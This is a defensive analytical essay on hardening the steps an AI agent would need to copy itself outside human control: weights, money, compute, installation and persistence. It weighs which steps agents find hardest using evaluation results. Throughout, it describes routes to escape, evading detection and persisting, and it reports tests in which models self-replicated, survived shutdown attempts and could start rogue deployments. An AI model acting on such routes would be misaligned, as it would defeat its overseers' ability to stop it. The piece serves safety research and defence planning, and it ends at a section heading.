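# Hardening the weakest link against rogue AI replication

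## What an AI system would need to copy itself and survive outside human control

In rogue replication, an AI system makes and runs copies of itself that no person or organisation controls. Such systems are agents, programs that connect a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to tools like a web browser and a command line, so that the model's output can operate software, open accounts and send payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that researchers had shown AI systems continuing to run despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. By October, the AI company Anthropic had seen the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models complete the whole replication process, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data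 Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

AI companies run many copies of their models at once and can stop each one. A copy is rogue when nobody is in a position to stop it this way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen: people release a self-replicating agent on purpose, or an agent replicates on its own initiative. A deliberate release becomes rogue replication only once the people behind it have lost or given up control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that could pay their own costs, describes arrangements with and without such control. If all the copies draw on one shared wallet, the developer can still hinder them by withdrawing the money, which is not possible if each copy holds its own wallet.

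The idea took its present shape in 2023 at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team tested early agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean a combination of four abilities: making money, using money or other resources to get more computing power, installing and improving the system's own model and software on new machines, and recognising a failed strategy and trying another. Their agents managed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. The team worried that it would be hard to put any limit on the harm once copies escape control, because an assessment would have to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might spend their earnings on making the next ones more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic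 both listed autonomous replication in past versions of their safety policies as an ability that would require safeguards.

### The five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that to replicate in the real world, a system would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. The report sorts AISI's tests into four steps: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute (the processors, owned or rented, on which AI models run), replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. Getting money should be a separate, fifth step because a different set of companies controls access to it.

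The first step is to get hold of the weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a model has learned; a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse access to them, though by fairly crude means. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* points out that theft of the weights might be easy to detect, for instance if the developer limits how much data can leave the data centre. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, this step is already complete and nobody can block it. AISI adds that developers cannot patch weaknesses in such a model after release, because they no longer host it. Kinniment and colleagues left theft of weights out of their 2023 definition for a related reason, which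 was that they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked. Any obstacle to an open-weight model therefore has to come from the remaining four steps.

The system would also need money. Qu and colleagues set breaking even as the test, meaning that over some period, expected revenue must at least cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They regard this as difficult for current agents, which can often do isolated tasks but have little record of supporting themselves over long periods. An agent also needs somewhere to receive and keep the money. Banks and payment companies can refuse it because it has no legal identity with which to open an account, and the online marketplaces where it might look for work can refuse it too. Cryptocurrency makes refusal by banks and payment companies less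 of an obstacle. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls it, and no company can disable the wallet itself, but businesses can still refuse to accept the coins or exchange them for ordinary money.

The third step, obtaining compute, usually requires becoming a provider's customer. A cloud provider can refuse to open an account, limit how much a new customer can rent, or require a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies the customer's identity before and during service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave identity checks for cloud computing as an example of a key step that models could not reliably complete.

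It is less certain how long AI systems will need data centres for compute. In Anthropic's October tests, Reuters reported, models smaller than 30 billion parameters showed some ability to replicate but had trouble getting through every stage. Anthropic nevertheless suggested that small models may be months away from replicating on internet-connected consumer devices, and KSL's version of the story gives smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes as examples. An agent running on a smart oven would not depend on a cloud provider that could shut it down. Only the owner, the manufacturer or the network operator could intervene, and few owners check their ovens for unfamiliar software.

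Then the copy has to work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only when the agent has reproduced its weights, its application code and its runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs to run) on other machines, without human supervision. The receiving machine also needs enough fast memory to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 30-billion-parameter model fills about 60 gigabytes and a trillion-parameter model about two terabytes. Most of the difficulty is technical, since outside parties have comparatively little say over installation. The host could object, but general-purpose cloud services let customers install what they like.

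The last step, keeping the copies running undetected, is ongoing. The host can suspend a machine, a payment company can freeze an account, and police can seize equipment. But Qu and colleagues argue that a lineage of copies can survive partial shutdowns when new working copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. This makes any single takedown less decisive, but the lineage must keep finding money and compute for replacements, so checks on either can hinder it repeatedly.

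An uncontrolled copy running inside the developer's own data centre can skip most of these steps. Redwood Research uses the term "rogue deployment" for any running of a model without its developer's safety measures, whether internal, in the developer's data centre, or external, on hardware the developer does not control. An internal deployment needs no money, rented compute or stolen weights, so banks and cloud companies have no chance to refuse it. Redwood Research thinks it may be much harder to prevent than theft of the weights. It is easier to end, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can switch everything off, though doing so is expensive. To survive a shutdown, the system would have to get out of the data centre, and the five steps would then apply.

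### Copies that carry their weights and copies that do not

An AI agent can copy itself without copying the model's weights. It can copy only its instructions, memory and software to a new machine, then send each request for a decision over the internet to a company that runs the model. Such a software-only copy is small, quick to move and can run on a cheap, ordinary server. A weight-carrying copy includes the model and needs far more expensive processors, at least for large models.

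A software-only copy depends on the model company for every decision. The company receives every request, sends every reply and can close the account at any moment. If many copies share one account, closing it stops them all at once. Qu and colleagues identify this kind of choke point in agents that have money but remain tied to a particular host or to an account that requires identification: shutting down the instance disables the agent, however much money it has. A weight-carrying copy doesn't depend on a model company once it is running, though it still needs a host.

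The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires the weights to move, so it would exclude software-only copies, but Qu and colleagues include them. The wider definition seems better for judging defences, because a model company that cannot tell rogue agents from its millions of legitimate customers does not control those agents in practice, even though it could cut them off once it recognised them. Recognising them is the task of provider-side detection, in which a cloud host or model company spots a rogue agent from the activity it can see on its own service.

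Open-weight models make this contrast somewhat less sharp. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, so a software-only copy that loses one supplier might switch to another. Its survival then depends on the whole market, and especially on the least strict supplier.

### Steps and routes

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) offers a convenient way to set out such problems, as a branching diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the means of reaching it below. Some branches are alternatives. For example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting through the door. Other branches are joint requirements. To overhear the combination, the burglar must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud. A goal is impossible if any one of its joint requirements is impossible or, where the branches are alternatives, if all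 of them are.

To replicate, an AI system must complete every one of several steps, but it needs only one workable route through each. It could get compute, for example, from a large cloud company, a small one, privately owned hardware or machines that belong to somebody else. A defender therefore has to block only one step, but has to block every workable route through it.

An AI agent needs money to replicate only if it pays for compute. An agent that runs on other people's machines without permission may not need any, so payment monitoring can at most block the paid routes to compute.

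### Two meanings of "weakest link"

In security, the weakest link usually means the defender's most vulnerable point. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares it to a city wall of uneven height, where the chance of a successful defence depends on the lowest stretch. Attackers look for that stretch, so raising the wall elsewhere does not help. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had analysed the same situation in 1983.

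In rogue replication, the chain is the attacker's rather than the defender's. The attacker is the AI system itself or whoever released it, and the weakest link is the step where the attacker is most likely to fail. Hardening means deliberately making a step less likely to succeed or making it require more resources.

The older meaning of "weakest link" also applies within each step. Defenders have to fix their own weakest link while they look for the attacker's, because a step is only as hard as its easiest route. For compute, that route may run through whichever provider checks its customers least. Varian's model gives a reason to expect such a provider. When security depends on the minimum effort, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is, and reliability tends to fall as participants are added. A market with hundreds of sellers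 of computing power is close to that case.

### The argument for hardening one step

The strategy rests on five premises:

1. Rogue replication needs every step to succeed.
2. At least one step is hard for AI systems.
3. Defenders can make that step harder at an acceptable cost.
4. Attackers cannot avoid the added difficulty by taking another route.
5. The difficulty lasts long enough to matter.

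If all five hold, defenders can greatly reduce the danger without having to win at every step.

Network security offers a precedent. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin divide an intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to acting inside its network. They call this a "kill chain", because the intruder must get through every stage and "just one mitigation breaks the chain". They still recommend countermeasures along the whole chain, because intruders return and adjust. In the paper's illustrative example, an attacker changes tools between December and March and gets past defences that had worked the first time, but a defence at another stage stops the attack. The paper is therefore weak support for putting most of the effort into a single step.

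The second premise depends on measurements that quickly go out of date. But Anthropic's October result counts against it less than the headline suggests, because the tests left out some security steps, and hardening would add obstacles of that sort.

Qu and colleagues dispute the fourth. They argue that agents could spread across providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They may well be right, but how much this weakens the strategy depends on its aim. If the harm grows with the number of rogue agents, having fewer of them would be a real gain. Rarity would help much less if a single surviving lineage could do grave damage, or could multiply later when conditions improve. Qu and colleagues cite early malware as something that looked marginal at first but had lasting effects.

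As for the fifth, the strategy may not need the hardened step to hold permanently. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders foreseeing a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it widely. It is referring to the safeguards that companies put on their most capable models, which it thinks can delay misuse without preventing all of it. By the same reasoning, hardening a step could be worthwhile even if the step eventually fails, provided that defenders use the delay to prepare.

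## How much hardening one step lowers the chance of success

Rogue replication needs every step to succeed, so its overall probability, P, is the product of the probabilities of the five steps:

P = p(weights) × p(money) × p(compute) × p(installation) × p(persistence)

Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance that an attempt completes that step given that it completed the earlier ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same model for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They call it an AND-gate, after the electronic circuit that switches on only if all its inputs are on, and note that the formula is the chain rule of probability.

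Nobody knows the real chance of success at each step. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, weighed two studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results. Neither showed an AI system sustaining itself without human help through a realistic chain of obstacles. The following chances are therefore invented to show the arithmetic: 0.5 for weights, 0.8 for money, 0.7 for compute, 0.4 for installing copies, and 0.2 for persistence. Persistence is the weakest link because it has the lowest chance of success. The product of the five numbers is 0.0224, so an attempt succeeds a little over 2% of the time.

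| Step | Chance of success (invented) | P after halving this step | Fall in P after taking 0.1 off this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 | 0.0112 | 0.0045 |
| Money | 0.8 | 0.0112 | 0.0028 |
| Compute | 0.7 | 0.0112 | 0.0032 |
| Installing copies | 0.4 | 0.0112 | 0.0056 |
| Persistence | 0.2 | 0.0112 | 0.0112 |

P is the product of the chances of success at each step, so halving any one of them halves P. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the same principle holds for layered defences in general, where the relative change at a layer matters rather than the absolute change. The multiplication alone is therefore no reason to harden the weakest link rather than another step.

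Subtracting a fixed amount from a step's probability gives a different answer. Taking 0.1 off persistence cuts P by 0.0112, or half, while taking 0.1 off money cuts it by only 0.0028, or an eighth. In general, P changes with one step's probability at a rate equal to the product of the other four probabilities, which is largest for the least likely step. Reliability engineers call this rate Birnbaum's measure, and Rausand works it out for two components in series in *System Reliability Theory*. ReliaWiki's *Reliability Importance* gives the example of a machine with three essential parts that work with probability 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where improving the 0.7 part raises the machine's reliability fastest. The same rate applies when defenders lower a step's probability to make replication fail.

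Defenders should not always work on the weakest link, because the same reduction in the chance of success can take more effort at one step than at another. Lowering persistence from 0.2 to 0.1 means stopping half of the copies that would otherwise have survived, while lowering money from 0.8 to 0.7 means stopping only one in eight of the attempts that would otherwise have been funded. The case for the weakest link depends on how much a given effort lowers the chance of success at each step.

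### Comparing measures by cost

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes the comparison easier:

ln P = ln p(weights) + ln p(money) + ln p(compute) + ln p(installation) + ln p(persistence)

Suppose a measure costs c and lowers the probability of one step by a fraction r. Then ln P falls by −ln(1 − r), which is close to r when r is small. The other four steps drop out. With a limited budget, defenders should therefore choose the measure with the largest proportional fall per unit of cost, r/c, then look again and choose the next. (For large falls, −ln(1 − r)/c is more accurate, since two successive cuts of 20% make 36%, not 40%.)

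For example, suppose $10 million spent on detection would lower the chance of success at the persistence step from 0.2 to 0.16, a fall of 20%, and the same sum spent on identity checks would lower the chance at the compute step from 0.7 to 0.49, a fall of 30%. Detection would reduce P to 0.0179 and identity checks would reduce it to 0.0157. Identity checks would be the better buy, even though compute is one of the attacker's easier steps.

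Under this rule, a step's current difficulty matters only if it affects how much the next dollar achieves there. It may do so when attacker and defender are in a race. In *Resource allocation in two-layered cyber-defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) model an intruder who must get through each of two layers of a computer network before the defender detects the intrusion there. The intruder passes a layer with probability a/(a + x), where a is the intruder's strength at that layer and x is the defender's effort. Extra effort reduces this probability by the largest proportion where a + x is smallest, so against a fixed opponent the defender should start where the intruder is weakest. Suppose the intruder has strength 2 at one layer and 0.5 at the other, and the defender has one unit of effort. Spending it all where the intruder is weaker leaves the intruder a 33% chance of passing both layers,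 compared with 40% for an even split and 67% if it all goes to the other layer.

The advantage shrinks if the intruder can respond. Suppose the intruder had those strengths because it divided its resources equally, and it can now move them. If the defender leaves one layer unguarded, the intruder can shift nearly everything to the guarded one and raise its chance of success from one third to almost one half. The defender's best plan is then to put five sevenths of its effort into the layer where the intruder is weaker and the rest into the other, which holds the intruder to 40%. In Atkinson and Kress's example with seven layers, one of them far harder for the intruder than the others, both sides put 60% of their resources into that layer. This supports giving the weakest link the most attention, but not all of it.

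Persistence resembles such a race, since hosts try to find copies before the copies make more. An identity check is more like a gate that stops some share of those who reach it, so there is less reason to expect better value from hardening it when it is already hard. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg consider three successive layers of protection against global catastrophes and conclude that splitting the budget between all three is usually best.

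*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) studies measures that make a step more expensive without making success less likely. If an attacker must defeat every component, can choose the order, and faces equal costs for each, it should start with the component most likely to stop it, because failing early saves the expense of attacking the rest. The defender should then protect that component first if the same spending would raise the cost of attack equally for any component, but a component that is much cheaper to protect may deserve priority.

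In rogue replication, the order of the steps is mostly fixed, and persistence comes last. About 11% of attempts in the invented example reach it, so adding $1,000 to the cost of persistence adds $112 to the average cost of an attempt. Half of all attempts reach the money step, so the same increase there adds $500. A measure that only raises costs generally adds more to the average cost of an attempt when it applies near the start of the chain.

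### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

| Attempts | P = 0.0224 | P halved to 0.0112 | P cut twentyfold to 0.00112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 68% | 11% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 67% |

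With ten attempts, halving P still nearly halves the chance that any succeeds. With 100 attempts, it lowers that chance only from about 90% to about 68%, and with 1,000 it makes almost no difference. Defenders would have to cut P roughly twentyfold to lower the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%.

The number of attempts could become very large. Anterola and colleagues model expected harm as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. They warn that with fully autonomous attacks, the number of attempts may come to depend on what AI systems can do, because one actor running at machine speed could launch orders of magnitude more attempts than human attackers. Limits on how fast a new customer can open accounts or rent machines would reduce the number of attempts even if they didn't change the chance of success.

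Halving P always halves the expected number of successes, here from 2.24 to 1.12 per 100 attempts. This is a real gain unless a single surviving lineage is enough for disaster. Halving P also raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success from about 45 to about 89. An agent that must fund itself has to pay for failed attempts, as Qu and colleagues recognise in their break-even condition, so hardening a later step can also make the money step harder.

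### When attempts and steps affect one another

Attempts often fail for a shared reason. Suppose persistence depends only on whether hosts' detection software recognises this kind of agent. There is an 80% chance that it does and catches every copy, and a 20% chance that it does not and every installed copy survives. A single attempt still has a 2.24% chance of success, but 100 attempts now have only about a 20% chance of producing a survivor, instead of 90%, because there is an 80% chance that they all fail together.

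Cutting the 20% to 10% halves the overall chance of success, even with 100 attempts. Halving the chance of any other step leaves the overall chance at almost exactly 20%, since some attempts will complete that step anyway. This is a better argument for concentrating on one step than the product provides. A defence that stops a random half of attempts soon loses its value when the attacker tries repeatedly, but one that stops all attempts for the same reason keeps it. If that second kind of defence has a gap, though, every attempt can pass through it.

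Success at one step may also make later steps easier. An agent that earns a lot of money can rent better machines and replace lost copies faster. A payment check that reduces the agent's income without cutting it off would then also lower the chance of success at later steps, so P would fall by more than the effect on the money step alone.

Selection works in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the attempts that obtain compute come from capable agents, with a 15% chance of completing the last two steps, and half come from weak agents with a 1% chance. The average is 8%, which matches the invented example. A new identity check halves the number of attempts that obtain compute, but stops only the weak agents. P then falls from 0.0224 to 0.021, a drop of about 6% instead of 50%. Anterola and colleagues similarly assume that when access to an AI model is restricted to vetted customers, about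 1% of low-skilled attackers get access but nearly all state-backed ones do, because they can pose as legitimate users. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but it seems right that a check's overall refusal rate may be a poor guide to how well it stops the attempts most likely to succeed. For a similar reason, Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure is not usable when components depend on each other or share a cause of failure.

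A failed attempt can expose the attacker. If each failure carries a 10% chance that defenders identify and end the whole operation, even an attacker willing to try forever succeeds only about 19% of the time at the original P, and about 10% after defenders halve P. Repeated attempts reduce the benefit of hardening, but the risk of exposure restores most of it. This requires hosts, payment companies and model companies to connect one failure with the next attempt, which may happen somewhere else.

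Attackers can also learn from failure. Azaiez and Bier mention "probing" attacks, made partly to gather information about defences, but leave them to future work. Atkinson and Kress do the same with learning over repeated attacks. Even slow learning matters. If defenders halve P but each failure then raises the next attempt's chance of success by 1% of its current value, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 85%, close to the 90% before the hardening. From this point of view, a refusal that gives no detailed reason but alerts other defenders is better than an informative refusal that nobody else hears about.

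### The multiple-stage fallacy

A common objection to this kind of calculation is that it underestimates the overall probability. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cites an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with about 75% on prediction markets, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver later suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10–12%, as Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*.

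Yudkowsky identifies three errors. First, people don't condition properly on earlier successes. An agent that had earned money and rented servers without anyone noticing would probably be more capable than forecasters had supposed, so they should raise their estimates for the remaining steps. Second, people overlook other ways to complete or avoid a stage. Third, they tend to assign middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. For example, splitting the compute step into opening an account and renting the machines, and giving each a 0.7 chance, lowers P from 0.0224 to 0.0157 even though the actual chance of success is the same.

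Ignoring the connection between events can have grave consequences. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman tried for murder after two of her babies died. A paediatrician multiplied the one-in-8,500 chance of a single unexplained infant death by itself and testified that the chance of two such deaths was about one in 73 million. This multiplication treats the deaths as unrelated, but children in one family share genes and surroundings. A court convicted Clark in 1999, and she spent more than three years in prison before the conviction was overturned.

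Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the phases of an attack on a company network and got a success rate of 0.084. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, the model completed it in six of ten attempts, a rate about seven times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the phase estimates come from a ransomware scenario, while the test was about taking over a network. The test also gave the model its initial foothold, and leaving that phase out of the calculation raises the estimate to 0.14. Ten attempts is a small sample, and an earlier evaluation found three successes in ten. Still, even the 0.14 estimate is below both observed success rates.

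The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, and that the mistakes come from the inputs. A former forecaster for the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, is quoted in the comments below Yudkowsky's post as recalling that its best forecasters used the method all the time. The reply seems right, but it offers little reassurance when the inputs are guesses.

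A stronger reply applies to hardening, because the cost rule depends on proportional changes in P. If defenders halve one step's chance of success and leave the other steps as they were, P halves whether it was 2% or 30%, so errors about the other steps cancel out. The objection still holds wherever the level of P matters. Suppose the invented P is too low by a factor of seven and the true value is about 0.16. Ten attempts would then have an 82% chance of at least one success, and halving P would lower that only to 56%. Defenders who underestimate P would therefore expect too much protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Overlooked alternatives are a problem even for the cost rule, because a measure that blocks only one route may not halve the step's chance of success.

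Measuring each step would help more than refining guesses. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) shows how this can work in network security, using tests in which the non-profit MITRE ran staged attacks against commercial security products. The results give a detection probability for each step of an attack. In one evaluation, a product had no chance of detecting the attacker after the sixth step. Spending on stopping the attacker before that point would have a very different value from spending on the same product's later alarms.

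## Which steps AI agents now find hardest

For rogue replication, the nearest thing to such measurements is RepliBench, a set of 20 tests AISI built to track the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's December 2025 Trends Report gives results for 11 of these tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. AISI normally runs each test ten times per model and averages the results. It keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret, but its examples include passing a KYC check at a financial service and buying compute from a cloud provider.

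The success rate at each step is more informative than the average, because a model must complete every step to replicate. To take invented numbers again, a model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four steps would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. A model with success rates of 95%, 85%, 40% and 20% has the same average but would complete all four in only about 6%.

AISI made such a breakdown for the five highest-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install copies on that compute and keep access to it. AISI does not explain the difference, but the later steps are probably harder partly because they take longer. Opening an account may take a few actions, while getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine can take a skilled person hours. In AISI's separate software tests, models almost never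 completed hour-long tasks in late 2023 but completed over 40% of them by mid-2025.

AISI plans to publish regular editions of the report, but this ranking still appears to be its latest. The ranking is more than a year old, so checking whether the same steps are still the hardest requires evidence from 2026.

### The mismatch with identity and payment checks

Agents did best in AISI's tests at the compute step, which identity checks (KYC) harden, and the money step, which payment monitoring hardens. Only provider-side detection hardens a step where they did badly. Taken at face value, these results suggest that identity checks and payment monitoring target the attacker's strongest steps rather than its weakest.

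That isn't decisive, since halving the chance of success at any step halves the overall chance. More seriously, the high scores may mean that the checks don't work. An identity check that agents can pass takes time and money from honest customers without making replication any less likely.

Supporters of identity checks can answer that simulated checks are easier than real ones. AISI describes its tests as simplified versions of real actions and warns that success in them does not guarantee success outside. A real provider can compare a document with outside records, ask further questions and keep watching the account, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this answer, finding that models could not reliably pass identity checks for cloud computing. Both findings can be true because obtaining compute involves several tasks, and an agent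 could be good at choosing and renting a server but bad at passing the identity check that comes first. The hardest task may therefore be part of a step that looks easy in tests.

But the tests simplify the other steps too. AISI's ranking would change only if the gap between test and reality were wider for money and compute than for installation and persistence. That seems likely for installation, where the obstacles are mostly technical and a laboratory can use the same processors and software as a data centre. It is doubtful for persistence, where much of the difficulty also comes from people and companies working against the agent. Passing real identity checks could therefore be harder for agents than installing copies, but still easier than staying undetected.

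The hardest step may also change as models improve. Installing copies depends on skill, so it will get easier. Greater skill does not give an agent the legal identity that an identity check requires, although it may help the agent deceive the checker or find a person willing to act for it. Identity checks could therefore become the weakest link, even if they are not now.

### Copying onto machines that testers supply

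Experiments on copying suggest that installation is getting easier, at least when researchers remove the obstacles around it. Chinese researchers have run some of the most direct tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a team led by Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents the job of keeping an AI service running smoothly as demand changed, to see whether they would deploy complete working replicas of themselves. In an earlier version of the test, an agent could keep the service available by expanding it in place, so it had less need to copy itself elsewhere. A newer version adds a threat of termination, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the deployed services to free up resources.

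Because the testers supplied the machines and access to them, the agents did not have to earn money, open an account or pass an identity check. The experiments therefore test installation and a limited form of persistence. Surviving an automated process that reclaims resources is easier than surviving a host who notices something odd and investigates. Copying also served the agents' assigned task, so a successful copy is weak evidence that an agent would replicate on its own initiative. An agent that ignored resource limits or instructions not to multiply would be more worrying, and the team lists such behavior among the risks.

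The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another laboratory study with a similar limit. Researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity. This shows that the model could copy them and would do so in that setting, but not whether it could have created the opportunity itself.

The amount of help testers give an agent can even change which step looks hardest. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, summarises an experiment in which an agent had to find weaknesses in a test network, exploit them and then copy itself. It succeeded about 80% of the time at finding weaknesses, 53% at exploiting them and 88% at copying, which multiply to the overall success rate of about 37%. Copying was the easiest step here, whereas AISI found installation to be one of the hardest. The most likely reason is that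 the agent had ready-made tools for copying. Anyone who releases an agent deliberately could supply similar tools, so AISI's ranking may fit an agent acting alone better than one that people have prepared to replicate.

Palisade Research concluded from its experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents.

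Anthropic's October tests went further towards a complete chain, but on consumer devices instead of data-centre machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes how a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The resulting systems can be very slow. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the team spread a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and that it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, usually less than a word) per second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

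In another test, GLM-5.2 tried to spread across eight simulated Android devices and reached all of them in four of five trials. Because the devices required no authentication, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records critics' objection that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the model in control ran elsewhere. This is a fair objection to calling the result a complete copy that includes the model's weights.

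### Joining the steps together

For small models, the hardest part may be joining the steps together. Zhou and Freeman found that such models could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. An early mistake can leave a wrong setting or a missing file that causes problems much later. Tests that give the agent a clean start at every step do not detect these problems, so their scores may be too high to use directly in the product formula.

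Stronger models seem to be overcoming this weakness. AISI's 2025 report found that leading models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks that required success at several stages. By 2026, its 32-step test of Claude Mythos Preview showed a large improvement. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. An obstacle that works only because models lose their way is therefore a poor one for defenders to rely on.

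### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

Persistence has remained more of a weak point. The most useful evidence from 2026 comes from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

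Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on its own evaluations and on an exercise in which a tester embedded at Anthropic looked for gaps in the company's defences. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

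METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents had considerable technical skill and, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. But they lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to make a deployment withstand a serious investigation, as Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises the finding.

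As in AISI's ranking, starting was easier than persisting, but the two results concern different settings. An agent deployed internally doesn't need to obtain money or compute, but it faces a defender who can inspect the machines it runs on. A copy on rented hardware would find it harder to get started, but the hardware's owner would know much less about what was running on it. METR's result may therefore overstate how hard persistence would be for a copy that had already escaped.

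The pilot also had limits as an independent check. Companies could withdraw without public notice, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that needing good working relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

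Those conclusions are also nine months old, and the claim that agents cannot keep a rogue deployment going is based on models that the companies have since replaced. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after the assessment, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

### Whole chains under real defences

None of these tests put an agent through every step while defenders tried to stop it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted. The Trends Report found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. The report's scores could also be too low, because AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build the best possible software around them.

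The October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated autonomous replication "speculative". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers 19 studies, including some on other abilities such as deception and persuasion. Three researchers independently judged whether each study measured the ability it was meant to, whether it covered the whole of that ability and whether its findings would carry over to the real world. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and none of the studies did well on carrying over to the real world.

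The reviewers suspect that responsible researchers may never close this gap for the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic test of replication would require releasing an agent that nobody could be sure of recalling. Defenders could still test some steps more realistically without such a release. For example, a cloud company could let testers send supervised agents through its actual sign-up process, or a host could run harmless, contained copies on its own machines and record how long its staff took to find them. Such tests would measure how much real checks lower an agent's chance of completing those steps.

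Tests would need to measure speed as well as success. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on consumer devices might take days to double. If doubling took three days, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies every day to stop the total from growing. None of the existing tests measures how quickly device owners, hosts and network operators could find and remove them.

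## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

A know-your-customer (KYC) check lets a provider refuse an AI agent before it has anything to run on. Banks use these checks against money laundering, and compute providers could borrow most of the procedure. Because an AI agent has no legal identity, it can pass a properly conducted check only if a real person or company stands in for it. But the checks hinder an agent only if providers apply them to customers who rent as little computing power as it would, and most rules so far target much larger customers.

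### What a full check involves

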